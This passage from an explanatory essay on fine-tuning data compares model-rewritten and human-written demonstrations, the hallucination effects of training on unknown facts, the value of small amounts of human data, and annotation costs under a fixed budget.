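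In another test, GPT-4 paraphrased its own answers, which gave two sets with the same intended content but different perplexities. On algebra, Mistral reached 30.3% with the set at a perplexity of 2.10 and 23.1% with the set at 4.66. These perplexities correspond to typical token probabilities of 48% and 21%. The lower-perplexity set gave better results in all 12 comparisons, though by only 0.1 points in one. This is good evidence that wording affects the results, but an unusual paraphrase may also be less clear or contain new mistakes.

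A developer can make human demonstrations more familiar to a model by having the model rewrite them. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-chat each prompt with its original answer as a reference and asked it to write its own response. On mathematics problems, they kept the original answer if the rewritten one reached a different result. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting set with ordinary SFT. They called this self-distillation fine-tuning, a name Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues later used for a different method.

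| AlpacaEval win rate after SFT | Authors of the original answers | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 22.09% | 61.60% |
| LIMA | Mostly people | 41.34% | 59.38% |
| Alpaca | An older OpenAI model | 27.62% | 65.07% |
| OpenHermes | Mostly GPT-4 | 65.28% | 72.91% |

Rewriting helped with every dataset. But Alpaca's model-written answers lowered the win rate nearly as much as Dolly's human-written ones, so human authorship wasn't the whole problem. Without further training, the chat model had a win rate of 66.04%, higher than any result for the first three datasets, so a developer who wanted only a high AlpacaEval score should have left it unchanged. GPT-4 judged the answers, and model judges tend to favour longer ones, which may also have lowered the scores for the human-written sets.

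Training also made the model less safe. Llama-2-7B-chat responded safely to 88.85% of harmful requests containing text designed to defeat its safeguards. This fell to 26.54% after training on Dolly and to 72.69% after training on the rewritten version.

Ren and colleagues also had the learner answer each question and GPT-4 correct the errors with as few changes as possible. After training on its own corrected drafts, Mistral scored 31.4% on algebra and 40.9% on HumanEval, slightly higher than after training on answers GPT-4 had written from scratch. On GSM8K it scored lower, at 56.2% against 59.7%.

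Training on responses that are familiar to the model is not enough if their content is poor. On the common-sense questions, Mistral scored 58.6% after training on its own answers that had reached the right choice, and 68.0% after training on human answers. Ren and colleagues found that many of Mistral's answers had reached the right choice through unsound reasoning.

### Facts the model does not know

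A human expert's answer may include facts the model never learned in pretraining. SFT then trains the model to make claims its existing knowledge doesn't support. Besides learning those facts, the model may learn a general habit of answering confidently when it doesn't know the answer.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was correct for all ten prompts, "maybe known" if it was correct for only some of them, "weakly known" if correct answers appeared only among the random samples, and "unknown"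 if none of the 170 answers was correct.

They then trained models on facts from a single category and tested them on different facts:

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known test facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
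| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had previously answered reliably. When training stopped early, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, it still answered 95.6% of those questions correctly. The model learns unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early leaves most of the unknown facts unlearned and avoids most of the harm.

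Gekhman and colleagues also trained on mixtures and fitted a line to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

If half the training facts are unknown and the model learns only the known half, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6%. If the model then learns the unknown half, accuracy drops to 36.4%. Removing the unknown facts before training also prevented most of the decline.

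*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings that may explain how fine-tuning on new knowledge leads to hallucinations. When a fine-tuned model is given an unfamiliar question, its answer tends to imitate the answers it learned for unknown training questions. The names in newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts.

Kopiczko and colleagues recommended repeating a small dataset of reasoning demonstrations until the model matches them almost perfectly, but Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unfamiliar facts did the most harm at that point. Reasoning demonstrations usually contain the information needed to reach the answer, whereas a bare fact can only be memorised.

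Answers written by a large model carry the same danger, because they can also contain facts that a smaller learner lacks. Gekhman and colleagues used short questions and an older model, and they measured invention only indirectly, through wrong answers. A developer who writes long answers could still apply the same check by asking the model about a demonstration's main facts before training on it.

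### What people can still supply

Human-written responses are most clearly useful for teaching a model one person's voice. DITTO learned a recognisable style from seven texts, and participants got better results by showing their style than by describing it. A general-purpose model can't provide this information unless it has already seen the person's writing. Rewriting the person's emails in words more familiar to the model would remove much of what the developer wants it to learn.

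Experts know things that no model does, such as how one hospital schedules its operations, but training on their demonstrations is an unreliable way to teach a model those facts. SFT can teach some new facts, as the experiment with recent news events showed, but it may also encourage the model to make things up. If the facts matter, putting the expert's notes in the prompt is probably safer. Demonstrations should be more useful for teaching how an expert approaches a problem, though none of the direct comparisons tested this with expert knowledge that the teacher model lacked.

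People also write differently from models and make different mistakes. *HREF* (2024) provides some evidence that this difference is useful, though in evaluation rather than training. Model judges agreed more with people when given a human-written reference answer than when given one by GPT-4-Turbo. Simpler similarity measures, however, worked better with the GPT-4-Turbo references, probably because model-written texts resemble one another in style. A developer who trains on model-written answers might therefore keep a few human-written ones for testing.

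In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) trained models on eight datasets for fact-checking and for answering questions about a text, gradually replacing the human examples with ones generated by GPT-3.5. Accuracy usually fell only a little when they replaced 90% of the human examples, but it fell much more when they replaced the last 10%. With training sets of 5,000 examples, models reliably did better when just 125 of the examples were human than when all were synthetic.

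The human examples helped even when the training and test questions came from different fact-checking datasets. This suggests that they didn't help only by resembling the test questions, which were also human-written. The models wrote or judged short claims and answers, so the result may not extend to an assistant's long responses.

The evidence that human writing is more diverse is mixed. In Ashok and May's data, 20.27% of the human claims in one fact-checking set were duplicates, compared with 5.50% of the synthetic ones. People also tended to ask about the beginning of a text, while GPT-3.5 drew on more of it. But the synthetic examples copied more wording from their sources. Greater variety alone therefore doesn't explain why the human examples were valuable.

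People may contribute more by writing instructions than by writing responses. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) paired human-written instructions with model-written responses and found that this worked better than having models write both. A developer with limited human time could therefore collect instructions from people and have a model write the responses.

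### What a fixed budget buys

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human preference judgement. With GPT-4o, they paid $0.0023 for a demonstration and $0.0011 for a preference judgement. Nobody seems to have published a price for editing a model's draft, so the table lists it at an assumed half the price of writing a demonstration.

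| Use of $1,000 | Price of each | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | $0.50 to $1.00 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Human edits of model drafts (assumed price) | $0.25 to $0.50 | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| Human pairwise judgements | $0.67 | 1,490 |
| GPT-4o demonstrations | $0.0023 | 435,000 |
| GPT-4o pairwise judgements | $0.0011 | 909,000 |

These prices make choosing between two answers look almost as expensive as writing one because the estimates come from different projects and tasks. The demonstration price is also far too low for expert work. If an expert earns $60 an hour and needs 20 minutes to write an answer, 5 minutes to edit a draft or 2 minutes to compare two answers, $1,000 buys 50 demonstrations, 200 edits or 500 comparisons.

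Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of demonstrations and preference pairs. With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, demonstrations alone generally worked best. With larger sets, a higher proportion of preference pairs worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. A developer with $1,000 for ordinary human annotation should therefore probably start with demonstrations, especially if the model has only been pretrained. This agrees with DITTO's small comparison of demonstrations and preferences.

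Model-written data are so much cheaper that human data have to be far better per example to be worth buying. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal cost. They priced human preference pairs at $1.30 each and synthetic ones at one or two cents, then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on the preferred responses and then with DPO. A model judged the results on helpfulness and summarisation.

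At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. On helpfulness, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summarisation, human data never caught up. Small amounts of human data could also make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human-judged pairs, and recovered only with about 6,000 pairs.

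Comparing datasets at equal cost hides differences in the quality of individual examples. For helpfulness, $100 buys about 9,800 synthetic pairs, while $13,000 buys 10,000 human ones. At these similar counts, the human pairs were more useful for two of the models, but not by as much as the 130-fold difference in price.

The experiment provides less evidence about human writing than its title suggests. In the best human dataset for helpfulness, AI assistants wrote the responses and people only judged them. The one helpfulness dataset of human-written replies came from Reddit, and training on it made every model worse. This result isn't a fair test of careful demonstrations, because Reddit scores also reflect visibility, humour and community norms, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

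Banerjee and colleagues found that mixing human and synthetic data didn't beat using the better source alone, but Ashok and May found that adding a little human data improved a synthetic set. The two studies used different tasks and different comparisons, with Ashok and May measuring the gain over purely synthetic data of the same size. On one of their datasets, matching the effect of 200 human examples took about 17,000 extra synthetic ones, or 85 per human example. At the prices above, one human demonstration costs as much as 217 to 435 from GPT-4o, so the 85 synthetic examples would still be cheaper. But when adding synthetic data no longer helps, trying 125 human examples is inexpensive. At $0.50 to $1.00 each, they cost at most $125.

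When a model's drafts are nearly right, editing them may be the best use of human time, since edits correct errors without making the text unfamiliar to the model. The evidence is indirect. GPT-4, not people, did the editing in the experiment with minimal corrections. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a small set of examples, rewritten and checked by people or Meta's best models, improved human ratings of an image-understanding model, but it doesn't compare editing with writing from scratch. For a personal style, writing from scratch may be worth the extra time, since a draft could pull the writer towards the model's phrasing.
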